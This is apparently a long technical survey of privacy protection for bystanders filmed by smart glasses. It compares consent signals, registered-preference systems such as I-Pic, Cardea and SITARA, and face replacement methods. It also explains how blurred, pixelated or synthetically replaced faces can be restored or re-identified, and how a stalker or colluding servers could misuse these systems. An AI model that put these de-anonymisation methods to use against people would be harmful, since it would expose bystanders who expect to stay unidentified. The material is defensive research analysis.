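Five people are too few to show what the public would choose, but the interviews revealed a practical problem. Some participants wanted to check the camera's screen to confirm that the radio request had worked, which a stranger cannot do. Confirmation matters because one request in ten failed when six people were moving. The camera could send a confirmation to the tag over the Bluetooth connection they already share, but an impostor's camera could send the same message without blurring anything.

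A tag can create its own privacy problem. The phone identifies each tag by its Bluetooth address, and if that address stayed the same all day, shops or strangers could use it to track the person carrying the tag. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of conflicts between people who use camera glasses and the people around them, warns that visible markers can also compromise privacy.

### Cameras that ignore the signal

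All these signals are requests that a device or its user can ignore. Shu and colleagues state that their system works only with devices and users that comply, and the same is true of BLINDSPOT. A hostile wearer can record with another app or an older camera, and the bystander would have no way to tell. If the maker has built support for a signal into the camera, the signal can work without any effort from a careless wearer.

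Even willing makers would need a common format, because a tag has to discover nearby cameras and each camera has to interpret the tag's messages. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call the lack of a standard protocol a significant hurdle. Hardware is less of an obstacle, since many phones already contain ultra-wideband chips and a phone's flashlight could replace the LED.

Ashok and colleagues suggested starting with a single code that everyone agrees means the photographed person wants protection. They estimated that three or four bits, or 8 to 16 codes, could cover the main preferences, such as "do not upload" and "do not reveal face". They also argued that any privacy solution has to be simple, and said that the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard for expressing privacy choices on the web, failed because it was too complex.

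Bo and colleagues proposed a protocol in which photo services, rather than cameras, check for tags. They modelled it on robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website search engines should leave alone. A few services handle most shared photos, and many already detect faces. Face detection took up to 95.6% of the processing time in the tests, so checking for tags as well would add little work. One advantage over signals to the camera is that a service could hide a tagged face even if the picture came from a hostile wearer's old phone. The protocol does nothing about pictures that the wearer keeps or sends directly to a face search engine.

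Bo and colleagues cited Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track users, as evidence that companies would cooperate. All the major browsers had adopted it by 2014, but most websites ignored the request, and the group developing the standard closed in 2019.

Meta's white paper on bystanders describes signals from the glasses to people nearby, but no way for those people to reply. The swipe would be the easiest reply to add, because the bystander needs no tag and a maker could build it into its own products before any standard existed. The glasses or phone would have to detect hands as well as faces fast enough for live video, and the headsets that Bukhari and colleagues tested with similar gestures could not do this.

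## Registered preferences, encrypted matching and restoring a face by consent

Software has to recognise a person before it can apply their wishes. If bystanders register a preference in advance, they don't have to notice the camera or make a gesture, and the preference still applies when they leave the picture and return. But registration requires stored face data and a face recognition model, which are what bystanders want to keep away from cameras. Designers have tried to limit the harm by choosing who holds the face data and where the comparison takes place.

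### Face data on the glasses or on a server

*FaceBlock* (2014), a demonstration for Google Glass, compares faces on the glasses themselves (Finin, Joshi and colleagues, *Privacy in a World of Mobile Devices*, 2014). A bystander's phone turns a picture of its owner into an eigenface, which approximates a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of standard images. When a Glass wearer comes near, the phone sends this face identifier over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, followed by a request to allow or block pictures. The request expires after a set time. The glasses compare each face in a new photo with the identifiers they have received and obscure those that match.

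Finin and colleagues also designed rules based on place, time, activity and who is present, such as a ban on pictures taken by colleagues at a weekend party. The bystander's phone would check these rules, so the glasses would receive the request but not the reason for it. The working version handled only simple allow and block requests. The survey by Bukhari and colleagues lists no evaluation of FaceBlock's usability, privacy or speed.

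Finin and colleagues argue that the identifier protects its owner even if someone intercepts it, because people find an eigenface hard to recognise. But the identifier must contain enough information for software to recognise the owner, so someone could stand in a railway station with a Bluetooth receiver, collect identifiers and later search photos for the owners' faces. Anyone who has the same standard images could also rebuild a rough picture of the face from the weights. FaceBlock leaves a face visible unless it has received a request to block that face.

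Cardea, the gesture system from Shu and colleagues, keeps the face data on a server. Each user registers 20 embeddings of 256 numbers and chooses when protection applies, based on location, nine types of scene (such as "medical care") and who else is in the picture. The photographer's phone computes an embedding of each face, removes the faces from the picture, and sends the embeddings and the edited picture to the server, which looks for registered users. Removing the faces does little to protect privacy, because a recognition system can identify people from the embeddings.

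The rule about companions makes the database more intrusive. If Alice does not want to appear in photos with Bob, she uploads ten embeddings of his face. Cardea counts Bob as present if at least half of these embeddings are within a cosine distance of about 0.5 of another face in the photo. The server therefore holds face data on Bob, who may never have registered, and its operator can find out when the two were together.

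In the small test that produced the 80.4% protection figure, Cardea recognised 98.5% of faces correctly but identified only 77.7% of scenes. It left visible 91.0% of the faces that did not need hiding. Processing took up to 5 seconds per photo, mostly because of the network, and a phone could process about 2,000 photos with five faces each on one charge. Cardea does not alter the faces of people it does not recognise, so it does not protect anyone who has not registered.

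### How I-Pic compares encrypted faces

In *I-Pic*, Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016) tried to apply registered preferences without giving bystanders' face data to the camera or the photographed faces to a server. They first surveyed 227 people about being photographed in eleven kinds of place. Only 12.7% gave the same answer for every kind, so I-Pic lets users set different preferences by place and time.

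Each user chooses an agent, an online service that acts for them, and gives it about 15 photos. The agent uses these to train a classifier, a list *w* of 128 weights. To check whether a new face belongs to the user, the software multiplies each of the 128 numbers in the face's embedding *x* by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The face matches if the sum is above a threshold *E*.

The user's phone regularly broadcasts the address of the agent, an encrypted user ID and an encrypted preference ("show" or "blur") over Bluetooth. The encryption key changes every 15 minutes, so the messages contain no constant identifier that a shop could use to track the phone. Cameras store each broadcast for 10 minutes and compare faces only with those of users whose broadcasts are still stored. This keeps the gallery small, which limits false matches.

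The comparison uses Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers that remain encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the power *c* gives the encryption of *c* times the number. The agent can therefore compute an encrypted score from an encrypted embedding:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(x_1)^{w_1} \times \mathrm{Enc}(x_2)^{w_2} \times \cdots \times \mathrm{Enc}(x_{128})^{w_{128}} = \mathrm{Enc}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_{128}x_{128})$$

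For an embedding (2, 3) and weights (4, 5), the result decrypts to 8 + 15 = 23. The full exchange works as follows:

1. The camera encrypts the embedding with its own key and sends it to the bystander's agent by way of the camera's agent.
2. The bystander's agent computes the encrypted score, adds a random number *R* and returns the result.
3. The camera decrypts it. If the score is 23 and *R* is 1,000, the camera gets 1,023, which reveals nothing about the score without *R*.
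4. The two agents check whether 1,023 is greater than *E* + *R* by means of a garbled circuit, a scrambled calculation that one party prepares and the other runs, without either seeing the other's input.
5. If it is greater, the camera receives the key to the bystander's preference and edits the photo accordingly.

The random number prevents a dishonest camera from copying the classifier. Without it, the camera could submit a made-up embedding with a 1 in the first position and 0s elsewhere, and the score would be the first weight. Repeating this for the other 127 positions would reveal the remaining weights.

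I-Pic blurs faces that match nobody, and it uses the strictest preference if a face matches several people. If the network fails, it blurs the faces it could not check and keeps an encrypted copy of the original so that it can uncover them later. The frames stay on the camera, which sends only encrypted embeddings, although Al Aaraj and Markopoulou criticise I-Pic for sending frames to a cloud service. They also criticise it for failing offline, but losing the connection leads to more blurring.

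The stronger objection is that the system relies on trusting both agents. The bystander's agent holds the classifier and must keep it secret, and the camera's agent must build the garbled circuit honestly. If the two colluded, they could subtract *R* and read the true scores. The bystander's agent could then substitute weights of 1 and 0, as in the attack above, and extract the embedding of anyone in the photo. Aditya and colleagues write that neither agent learns whether a user appears in a photo, but in their description the camera's agent unscrambles the result before passing on the key, so it would apparently see that someone had matched.

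The encryption also cannot prove that an embedding came from a new photo. A stalker could compute one from a woman's profile picture and submit it along with Bluetooth broadcasts received through the wall of her flat. If a key came back, the stalker would know she was at home. Aditya and colleagues acknowledge that a device can send a request without taking a picture.

Encrypted face comparison predates I-Pic. *Privacy Preserving Face Retrieval in the Cloud for Mobile Users* (2017) describes SCiFI, a 2010 system that counted the differences between two encrypted strings of bits. *Enable Portrait Privacy Protection in Photo Capturing and Sharing* (2014) proposed a way to find people in pictures by privately measuring the distance between lists of numbers. I-Pic added the Bluetooth step, which determines whose face data to use.

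*PoliteCamera* (2020) matches bystanders by facial attributes rather than identity. The bystander's phone shares a list of attributes, and the photographer's phone blurs the face that fits it. This assumes that two strangers nearby are unlikely to share every attribute. Suppose the list has ten yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the population and independent of the others. In a room of 40, there is about a 4% chance that someone else fits the list. But if the software judges each attribute correctly 95% of the time, it gets all ten right for only about 60% of faces. A longer list would reduce mix-ups but cause the software to miss more requests.

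### I-Pic's accuracy, delay and energy use

To test I-Pic, Aditya and colleagues registered 15 volunteers and took 387 photos on a campus, at a tea gathering, in offices and at a crowded party. They measured privacy on 120 of the photos, which contained 687 faces. They assigned "show" to the 185 people who had posed and randomly assigned "show" or "blur" to the other 502. I-Pic left 97 faces visible that should have been blurred.

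The I-Pic paper reports this as 14% of all faces, but only people with a "blur" preference could be exposed. If the random choice split the 502 evenly, about 251 had that preference, and I-Pic exposed 97 of them, or about 39%. Most of the 97 (70) were less prominent bystanders, whose faces are harder to recognise.

Missed detections caused most of the exposures. I-Pic's detector found 68.6% of the 1,673 faces in the full collection. OpenCV, a widely used software library, found 49.9%, and the detector built into Android found 5.5%. I-Pic would probably expose far fewer people with a current detector.

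I-Pic blurs faces it doesn't recognise, so recognition errors did less harm to bystanders, but they spoiled photos. The system recognised 85% of registered people whose faces were large, well lit and turned towards the camera, but only 20% of those in poor light or partly hidden. It left everyone who had agreed to appear unblurred in only 55 of the 120 photos.

Face detection often took 25 seconds per photo on a 2014-era tablet and accounted for 70–80% of the total processing time. The photographer could view the picture while processing ran in the background, but could not share it until processing finished. A photo with 30 faces and 40 people nearby used about 18 mAh, so the tablet's 5,100 mAh battery could process 288 such photos. A 200 mAh battery, typical for smart glasses, could process about 11. Newer chips would reduce this energy use considerably, and most of the encrypted matching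 can run on the agents' servers.

### SITARA: blurring first and asking later

Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues presented SITARA in March in *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026). The camera hides every face and keeps encrypted originals, so a bystander who later agrees can have their face restored. The prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, instead of glasses. The project's public code repository, SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, describes three tiers.

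The first tier runs on the camera. A detector searches some frames for faces, and the software tracks pixel motion to follow them through the frames in between. A second model marks points on each face, and the software blurs the area they enclose. It encrypts the original pixels and an embedding of each face with AES, a standard cipher, and saves them alongside the blurred video.

The team tested the detector on frames they had filmed with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and labelled by hand, and have released 16,500 of them. They compared it with Meta's EgoBlur by average recall, roughly the share of faces found:

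| Footage | SITARA | EgoBlur |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| One face | 99.7% | 100% |
| Five faces | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| Head movement | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| Bystander movement | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Faces far away | 100% | 100% |

SITARA scored slightly higher than EgoBlur on average precision (94.2% against 93.5%), a measure that penalises false detections. But it had lower recall, meaning it found fewer of the faces, especially in groups, and recall matters more to a bystander. Both detectors were perfect on faces classed as "far". This suggests those faces were still fairly close to the camera, because EgoBlur protected at most 59.9% of faces in the street footage that Buettner and colleagues used.

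The prototype appears to run slower than real time, although its repository describes it as real-time. Recording without protection took 10.0 seconds on average and used 40 joules. Blurring and encryption raised this to 13.7 seconds and 67 joules. If the clips were ten seconds long, as the first figure suggests, the prototype fell behind the camera. The time also grew with the number of faces, from 10.0 seconds for scenes with none to 48.9 seconds for scenes with five. Unblurred frames have to stay in memory until the software processes them.

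A 200 mAh smart-glasses battery holds about 2,700 joules, so the extra 27 joules per clip would use about 1% of a charge. A chip designed for glasses should use less energy. Storage grew by 23%, mainly from keeping the originals.

In the second tier, the wearer's phone can cover each blur with a synthetic face that follows the marked points, which makes the video look more natural without using the original pixels. But the phone needs those points in readable form, and because they describe the shape of the face, they may help someone recognise it.

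Khawaja and colleagues call the quality of SITARA's synthetic faces competitive with the best existing methods. In the repository's figures, however, the comparison method, which had access to the unblurred faces, was about twice as good on three of the five measures. The typical displacement of facial points was 15.9 for SITARA and 8.8 for the comparison method, so SITARA's faces follow movements less accurately. Adding the synthetic faces raised the average time to 22.9 seconds and the average energy use to 112 joules.

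Two of the other measures compare the result with the original video, pixel by pixel or pattern by pattern. Their scores are hard to interpret, because a synthetic face that looked more like the real person would score better while protecting that person less. The gap is still a useful estimate of what the wearer gives up when the software cannot use the original face.

The third tier restores the original face. The phone keeps the encrypted faces and sends the encrypted keys and embeddings to a trusted third party. The third party decrypts the embeddings, compares them with those of registered people and asks anyone who matches for consent. If that person signs a request, the third party decrypts the relevant key and returns it, and the phone puts the face back into the video. The team calls this a split-key protocol because the faces stay on the phone, which can't use a key until the third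 party decrypts it.

*Artifact* (2026), the package of code and data that accompanies the paper, simulates the third party. Its restoration demo matches faces against images in a local folder and assumes that the person has agreed. The demo shows that the software can decrypt and replace a face, but not how often a real service would find the right person or how long that person would take to answer.

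### Finding the person who has to agree

SITARA can ask for consent only if the bystander has registered a face and a way to contact them. Everyone else stays blurred, which protects them but frustrates a wearer who has filmed an unregistered friend. Restoration would work for most people only if most people registered, and the third party would then hold the kind of face database that makes strangers identifiable.

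A large gallery also makes false matches likely. A wrongly matched person would receive a request about a video they do not appear in, and approving it would release a stranger's face. Showing them the face first would prevent this mistake, but it would also reveal the face to the wrong person.

SITARA could reduce the problem by borrowing I-Pic's Bluetooth step. The glasses could record which registered phones were nearby, and the third party could search only their owners' faces. At a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 40 faces would give a wrong match in about one search in 25,000. But the third party would also receive a list of the registered people near the wearer.

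Bystanders also need to know something about the request before they can decide, such as who filmed them and where, but each detail reveals more to the third party. SYSNET-LUMS suggests giving a little information at first and more if the bystander asks. For *See Me If You Can* (2026), the same team interviewed nine wearers and nine bystanders about a system of this kind. The bystanders considered it essential to be asked first. The interviews also raised the problem of consent fatigue, and the team recommends letting people set standing rules, such as always agreeing to requests from family. Such rules would reduce the number of requests, but a broad one could release a face in a situation the bystander had not foreseen.

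### Encrypting the face or deleting it

The four systems place their trust in different parties:

| System | Who holds registered face data | Faces that match nobody | Who could expose the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceBlock | Every nearby device that receives it | Visible | Anyone with a receiver |
| Cardea | A central server | Visible | The server's operator |
| I-Pic | An agent the bystander chooses | Blurred | That agent, or the two agents together |
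| SITARA | A third party | Blurred | The third party, especially together with the wearer |

All four also depend on the camera's software being trustworthy, because it handles the picture before any face is hidden or encrypted. I-Pic shows the photographer the unedited picture immediately, so the photographer can copy it by photographing the screen with a second phone.

A thief who steals a phone containing SITARA recordings gets the blurred video, the facial points and any synthetic faces. The originals are encrypted, so the thief cannot view them without the keys, provided the camera has erased its own copies. But a thief who can unlock the phone could also see every face that a bystander had already agreed to restore, and withdrawing consent at that point would not remove copies.

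Even without the pictures, a dishonest third party can decrypt the embeddings and compare them with its gallery to list the registered people each wearer has filmed. With the wearer's help, it could also restore any face without consent. An attacker who broke into both the third party's systems and the wearer's phone could do the same, and a court might order the third party and the wearer to cooperate.

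Keeping an encrypted face therefore protects a person less than deleting it. Deletion removes the risk from a leaked key, as long as no copy of the original survives. With encryption, someone who copies the file today can open it years later if the key leaks, and the person can't replace their face as they could a stolen password. Anyone with SITARA's blurred video can also try to recognise the person without a key, a risk that depends on how well the blur hides them.

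The argument for encrypting faces is that wearers will resist losing them permanently. A parent who films a school play has good reason to want a child's friends back in the picture once the friends' parents agree, and wearers who know faces can be restored may be less likely to turn the protection off. Police or a court may also need the original if the recording shows a crime.

Limiting how long anyone can restore a face would preserve most of this benefit. The third party could use a new master key each month and destroy the old one after, say, 30 days. Every face encrypted under the old key would then be unrecoverable, even in copies the third party does not know about. The wearer and the bystander would still have to trust the third party to destroy the key, since neither could easily check. When the wearer takes a picture only to ask an AI assistant a question, they rarely need the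 faces again, so the glasses could delete them.

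## What replaces the face, and whether it can be undone

What software puts in place of a bystander's face determines how much an attacker can still learn from the picture. The attacker may try to reconstruct the original face, which is called restoration, but can often re-identify the person without doing so.

### Blur, pixelation and solid masks

The three oldest replacements follow one formula. Let *X* be the original picture, *R* the replacement, and *M* a mask that is 1 for every pixel of the face and 0 elsewhere. With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the published picture is

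$$X' = X \odot (1-M) + R \odot M$$

With a solid mask, *R* is black everywhere, so the picture keeps only the position and size of the face.

With Gaussian blur, each pixel of the replacement *R* is a weighted average of the original pixels around the same spot, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. Blurring a face of 112 × 112 pixels turns its 12,544 brightness values into 12,544 overlapping averages. Someone who knows the weights therefore has as many equations as unknowns and can largely solve for the original.

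Real blurring software rounds its results and takes shortcuts, which makes the equations harder to solve. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, found a way around this. Their attack starts with a guess at the original, blurs the guess with the same software and settings, and measures how far the result is from the published picture *y*. It then adjusts the guess to shrink the difference, over and over. If *G* is the blurring operation, the attack looks for

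$$x^* = \arg\min_x \| y - G(x) \|$$

A team from Meta's FAIR research lab rated Gaussian blur the least private of the four methods it tested. It assumed an attacker who knows the exact software, settings and mask. An attacker could plausibly learn these for a product anyone can buy and study, but would find it harder for a single photo of unknown origin.

Pixelation divides the face into square blocks and replaces every pixel in a block with the block's average brightness. Suppose an 8 × 8 block at the hairline has 40 dark pixels with a brightness of 60 and 24 lighter ones with a brightness of 180. The average is (40 × 60 + 24 × 180)/64 = 105, so all 64 pixels become 105 and the exact line of the hair disappears. A 112 × 112 image of a face is reduced to 14 × 14 = 196 values. Anyone trying to recover the original has one equation for every 64 unknown pixels, and Mahloujifar's team could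 not reliably reverse pixelation when the blocks were coarse enough.

However, an attacker can skip the reversal, pixelate photos of known people in the same way, and compare the results. Here are four neighbouring blocks from such a comparison, with invented values:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published picture | 105 | 172 | 168 | 98 | |
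| Known photo of Anna, pixelated | 109 | 170 | 171 | 96 | 33 |
| Known photo of Ben, pixelated | 84 | 181 | 150 | 121 | 1,375 |

Anna is by far the better match. A real comparison would use all 196 blocks. The attacker may not know where the grid begins, but with 8 × 8 blocks there are only 64 positions to try.

The 196 values can hold more than enough information to tell people apart. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes 33 bits, and 196 values of 8 bits each can hold 1,568. Much of what they hold describes lighting, pose and expression instead of identity, so the calculation shows only that pixelation does not rule out identification.

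Mahloujifar and colleagues also tested a matching attack, in which software learns from labelled examples which of a few options an obfuscated image shows. It worked on pixelated handwritten digits but less well on pixelated house numbers. These results are weak evidence about faces, which other researchers have tested directly.

### Training software on obfuscated faces

People learn to recognise faces from clear views, so they struggle to recognise pixelated ones, but an attacker can train a neural network on obfuscated faces directly. The attacker collects named photos of people who might be in the picture, obfuscates them all in the same way, and trains the network to match each altered photo to the right name. Because the obfuscation treats every photo alike, two altered photos of one person still tend to share a pattern of light and dark that the network can learn.

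In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003; journal version 2005), Newton, Sweeney and Malin altered 200 faces from FERET, a US Army photo collection, in various ways and tested whether Eigenfaces, a standard recognition method of the time, could still identify them. In what they called naïve recognition, the software compared the altered faces with clear ones. In parrot recognition, the attacker also altered the gallery of known faces and the training photos.

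| Alteration | Naïve recognition | Parrot recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

A designer who ran only the naïve test would conclude that a bar over the eyes works. The test was easy for the attacker, though, because each altered face came from the same photo as its match in the gallery. When Eigenfaces had to match two different unaltered photos of a person, taken within five minutes of each other, it was right only a little over 70% of the time.

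McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, tested their networks on photos that had not been used in training. Their larger experiment used about 66,000 photos of 530 celebrities, with 10 photos of each person held back for testing. They trained a separate network for each kind of obfuscation.

With clear photos, the network named the right celebrity 75.5% of the time. With 16 × 16 pixel blocks, which left 14 × 14 values per face as in the example above, it was still right 57.6% of the time, and the right name was among its top five guesses 72.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.19% of the time. In a smaller set of 40 people, pixelating faces down to about 6 × 7 values did not reduce accuracy. After YouTube's face blurring, accuracy fell from 95% to 57.8%, even though McPherson and colleagues could not identify any of the blurred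 faces by eye.

These networks could choose only among people whose photos the attacker already had. That is enough for someone who wants to know which colleague is in a picture, or for an online service that holds photos of its users. Searching the whole web for an unknown face would be much harder, since small errors add up over a large set of faces.

### Averaging over k people

Newton and colleagues proposed a method with a mathematical guarantee, called k-Same. It works on a set of faces with one picture per person:

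1. Choose a face and find the *k* faces closest to it, counting the face itself.
2. Average those *k* faces pixel by pixel.
3. Publish the average in place of each of the *k* originals, and remove them from the set.
4. Repeat until no faces are left. If fewer than 2*k* remain, average them all together.

The *k* people in a group now have identical pictures. Even perfect recognition software can only find the right group and guess, so the chance of naming the person behind any one picture is at most 1/*k*. This limit holds for any recognition software, present or future. In tests on 805 faces, the recognition rate stayed below 1/*k* for every *k* from 2 to 100.

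The bound depends on having one picture of each person and processing the whole set at once. Suppose two cameras each publish a passenger's face averaged with nine other people's faces, and the passenger's coat shows that both pictures are of the same person. If only the passenger belongs to both groups, an attacker who knows who is in each group can name the passenger. Video makes this worse because it contains hundreds of pictures of each person.

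A wearer's glasses also have no closed set of people to average over. They could blend a bystander's face with stored faces of strangers, but if those strangers are not among the attacker's candidates, the 1/*k* bound no longer holds. *k-Same-Net* (2019) replaces the blurry average with a more realistic face from a generative network and lets the operator set features such as expression and age, but it still requires a closed set.

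### Networks that learn to restore faces

An attacker can also train a network to turn obfuscated faces back into clear ones and then use ordinary recognition software. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tests this on 15 obfuscation methods, assuming an attacker who does not know how a method works but can run it on any photo. Someone could collect training data this way from a social media site that hides faces, by uploading thousands of photos and saving the obfuscated versions.

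Todt and colleagues trained the restoration network on photos of 4,500 celebrities and tested it on photos of 300 others. Recognition software identified an average of 49.2% of the restored faces across the 15 anonymisation methods, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The team judged 11 of the 15 methods at least partly reversible, including blur, pixelation and an eye mask.

Hidden faces can be recovered in two ways. Inversion reverses the operation that hid the face. It worked almost perfectly on methods that only shuffle pixels or blocks of pixels, because shuffling removes nothing. Reconstruction fills in the missing parts using the remaining pixels and what faces usually look like. One method with a formal privacy proof turned half the pixels grey, and a neural network restored the faces almost completely from the other half. The proof covered whether anyone could tell apart two images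 that differ in one pixel, not whether they could tell apart two people.

The attack did much worse when it was trained on images obscured with the wrong method, and gradually worse as the blur settings used in training moved away from the real ones. Keeping the settings secret therefore helps a little, until an attacker obtains the product. For most obfuscation methods, the attack still worked when trained on computer-generated faces, so an attacker does not need a large collection of real photos.

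Todt's team found four methods that resisted restoration: two variants of k-Same and two that generate a new face, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. The restoration attack identified at most 15% of people with any of them. An attacker may be able to identify more, because for three of the four, comparing the altered face with a gallery of faces altered in the same way worked better than restoring it.

### Synthetic faces

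A synthetic face is the only replacement here that can look like an ordinary photo. Most synthetic faces come from one of two kinds of generative model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

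Privacy depends less on the kind of model than on whether it receives the original face. DeepPrivacy deletes the face first, then fills the gap using the surrounding picture and a few landmark points. The new face fits the pose, but the expression, gaze and age may change. Its successor, *DeepPrivacy2* (2022), can also replace the whole body.

Deleting the face still leaves clues such as the hair, the outline of the head and the background. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) cites an experiment in which a solid mask was safest, while DeepPrivacy2 had a re-identification risk 22 times that of a random guess. The absolute risk depends on the number of people in the gallery. With 1,000 people, 22 times chance is 2.2%.

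Other generators take the original face as input and alter it until recognition software no longer finds a match. This method keeps the expression and gaze, and appears very safe in ordinary tests. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports that when two such methods, G2Face and RiDDLE, altered faces, three standard recognition models matched at most 1.1% of them to the originals. The same models matched 91% to 99.6% of unaltered faces.

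For each method, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026, *HYDRO*) then trained a network to reverse the alteration, using pairs of original and altered faces. The table gives the share of people whom recognition software found in the restored video frames, averaged over five recognition models.

| Method | At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
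| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

The generators had evidently left traces of the original face that a network trained to find them can use, though ordinary recognition models do not. This explains why Todt and colleagues found synthetic faces hard to reverse and Rosberg and colleagues found them easy. DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, which Todt tested, work from a picture with the face removed, while FIT, G2Face and FIVA start from the face itself.

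HYDRO also starts from the original face. It generates an altered face, adds random noise to hide any traces of the original, and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result. The restoration network was trained on HYDRO's final output, which gave the attack a fair chance to adapt. But the same team designed both the defence and the attack, and a stronger attack might recover more than 8%. Speed is also a problem on glasses, since an intermediate version of HYDRO needed 43 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, too slow for 30 frames per second.

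*NullFace* (2025) lets the user replace only part of a face, such as the eyes or the mouth. Todt's results with the eye mask suggest that this is a poor choice for bystanders, since every part of a face gives some information about who the person is. SITARA's synthetic faces, which follow the real face's landmarks, may share this weakness.

In video, any replacement has to stay in place in every frame. *Exploring AI-based Anonymization of Industrial Image and Video Data* (2024) tested DeepPrivacy2 on 14 recordings and found that when it replaced only the face, the video flickered between the new face and the original as people moved their heads. Replacing the whole body avoided this flicker, but errors around the hands hid what people were working on.

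### Recognition without a face

Hiding the face perfectly still leaves the person's hair, build, clothes, walk, companions and surroundings visible. If one photo from a party shows a guest's face and striped jacket, someone can use the jacket to recognise the guest in another photo where the face is masked.

*Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), by Seong Joon Oh and colleagues, studied whether people in social media photos can be identified when their heads are obfuscated. Its system compares people's appearance across photos and links the photos in a graph, so that a confident identification in one photo can help settle an uncertain one in another. The study varied how many named photos the system had of each person and how heavily the heads were obfuscated. It showed that hiding your face in one photo protects you less if other photos of you carry your name.

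How much the face helps to identify someone depends on whether people change clothes. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) notes that earlier work found almost no loss of accuracy when faces were blurred, perhaps because people wore the same clothes throughout. In data where they changed clothes, hiding the head reduced accuracy. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that a whole-body model performed better than face matching, and slightly better than the two combined.

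*Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) examined models built to search for objects in images and found that they could also re-identify people. Given only a person's upper clothing, an unprotected model scored 25.6% on mean average precision, a measure that reaches 100% when every picture of the right person is ranked ahead of all others. Retraining the model to suppress this ability cut the score to 3.0%.

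Vision-language models can combine clues that a matching system would treat separately, such as a name badge in one picture and a street sign in another. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 of these models on 36 kinds of private attribute and concluded that the privacy risk comes more from their reasoning than from their ability to read details in an image.

One approach is to replace the whole person. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a system that does this in three stages. First, it finds everyone in the video, using a vision-language model to check that each is a real person and not a painting or a shadow. Uncertain cases are treated as real. Next, it picks a new appearance for each person that differs in age, build, skin tone and clothing. Finally, it greys out the original people, and a video diffusion model draws new ones in the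 gaps.

Chen and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 clips. The attacker had a person from the first 40% of an original clip and had to find them in the last 40% of the altered clips, so matching a frozen pose would not help. In the original videos, the attacker succeeded 95% of the time. After MOSAIC, the success rates were:

| What the attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| General appearance | 24.5% |
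| Build, hair and face, ignoring clothes | 19.5% |
| Face | 4.9% |
| Walk | 42.6% |

Chance would be about 2%. Each person's walk survives because MOSAIC keeps their silhouette and movements, which make the video useful. A method that preserves an action exactly will also preserve the way that person performs it. MOSAIC also generates up to 81 frames together, so it suits recordings rather than live video.

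### What each replacement leaves usable

| Replacement | What it keeps of the face | How the picture looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Overlapping averages of nearby pixels | Soft and familiar | Restoration and trained recognition |
| Pixelation | One average per block | Coarse squares | Trained recognition, unless blocks are very large |
| Solid mask | Position and size | A conspicuous gap | Clues outside the face |
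| k-Same | Features that *k* similar people share | A slightly blurry stranger | Several pictures of one person |
| New face in a deleted gap | Pose, from a few landmarks | Mostly natural, with a changed expression | Hair, head shape and missed frames |
| Altered original face | Pose, expression and gaze | Most natural | Restoration from hidden traces |

Todt and colleagues asked 450 people how natural the altered photos looked. Only DeepPrivacy combined an above-average score with low reversibility. Several reversible methods looked worse, so weaker privacy protection does not guarantee a more natural photo.

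Whether a replacement face should preserve a feature depends on who needs it. A researcher studying road safety may need to know where pedestrians are looking, but a bystander in a holiday photo gains nothing from having their gaze preserved. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, include the pulse among the features to preserve, because software can estimate heart rate from tiny colour changes in facial skin. Preserving it is useful in a medical video, but in a stranger's recording it could reveal a bystander's heart rate without their agreement.

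### Tests a method should pass

The published tests are hard to compare. Wei and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and counted more than 60 datasets and 20 measures. They propose combining privacy, image quality and preserved features into a single score with a harmonic mean, so that a low value for any one of them pulls the score down sharply. With equal weights, scores of 0.1 for privacy and 0.9 for usefulness have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. However, the privacy part relies on standard recognition models, and G2Face looked safe on that kind of test until someone trained a network to restore its faces. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) lists the four usual criteria as image quality, whether software still detects a face, pose, and similarity to the original face's embedding, which also leave out an attacker who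 adapts.

A method for altering faces should first be tested against an attacker who has the product and has trained models on its output, both to recognise altered faces directly and to restore the original faces. Attackers can buy the glasses too. The recognition models in the test should include some that the designers did not use to build the method.

Tests should also give the attacker other photos of the same people, taken at another time, and several altered pictures of each person. This would show the gap in k-Same's guarantee. For video, a test should count a person as exposed if they can be identified from any frame, since averaging over frames hides the flicker that DeepPrivacy2 produced.

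Each result needs the number of candidates and the success rate of guessing beside it. MOSAIC's 4.9% for faces is more than twice the 2% that guessing would achieve among 50 clips, though it sounds close to zero.

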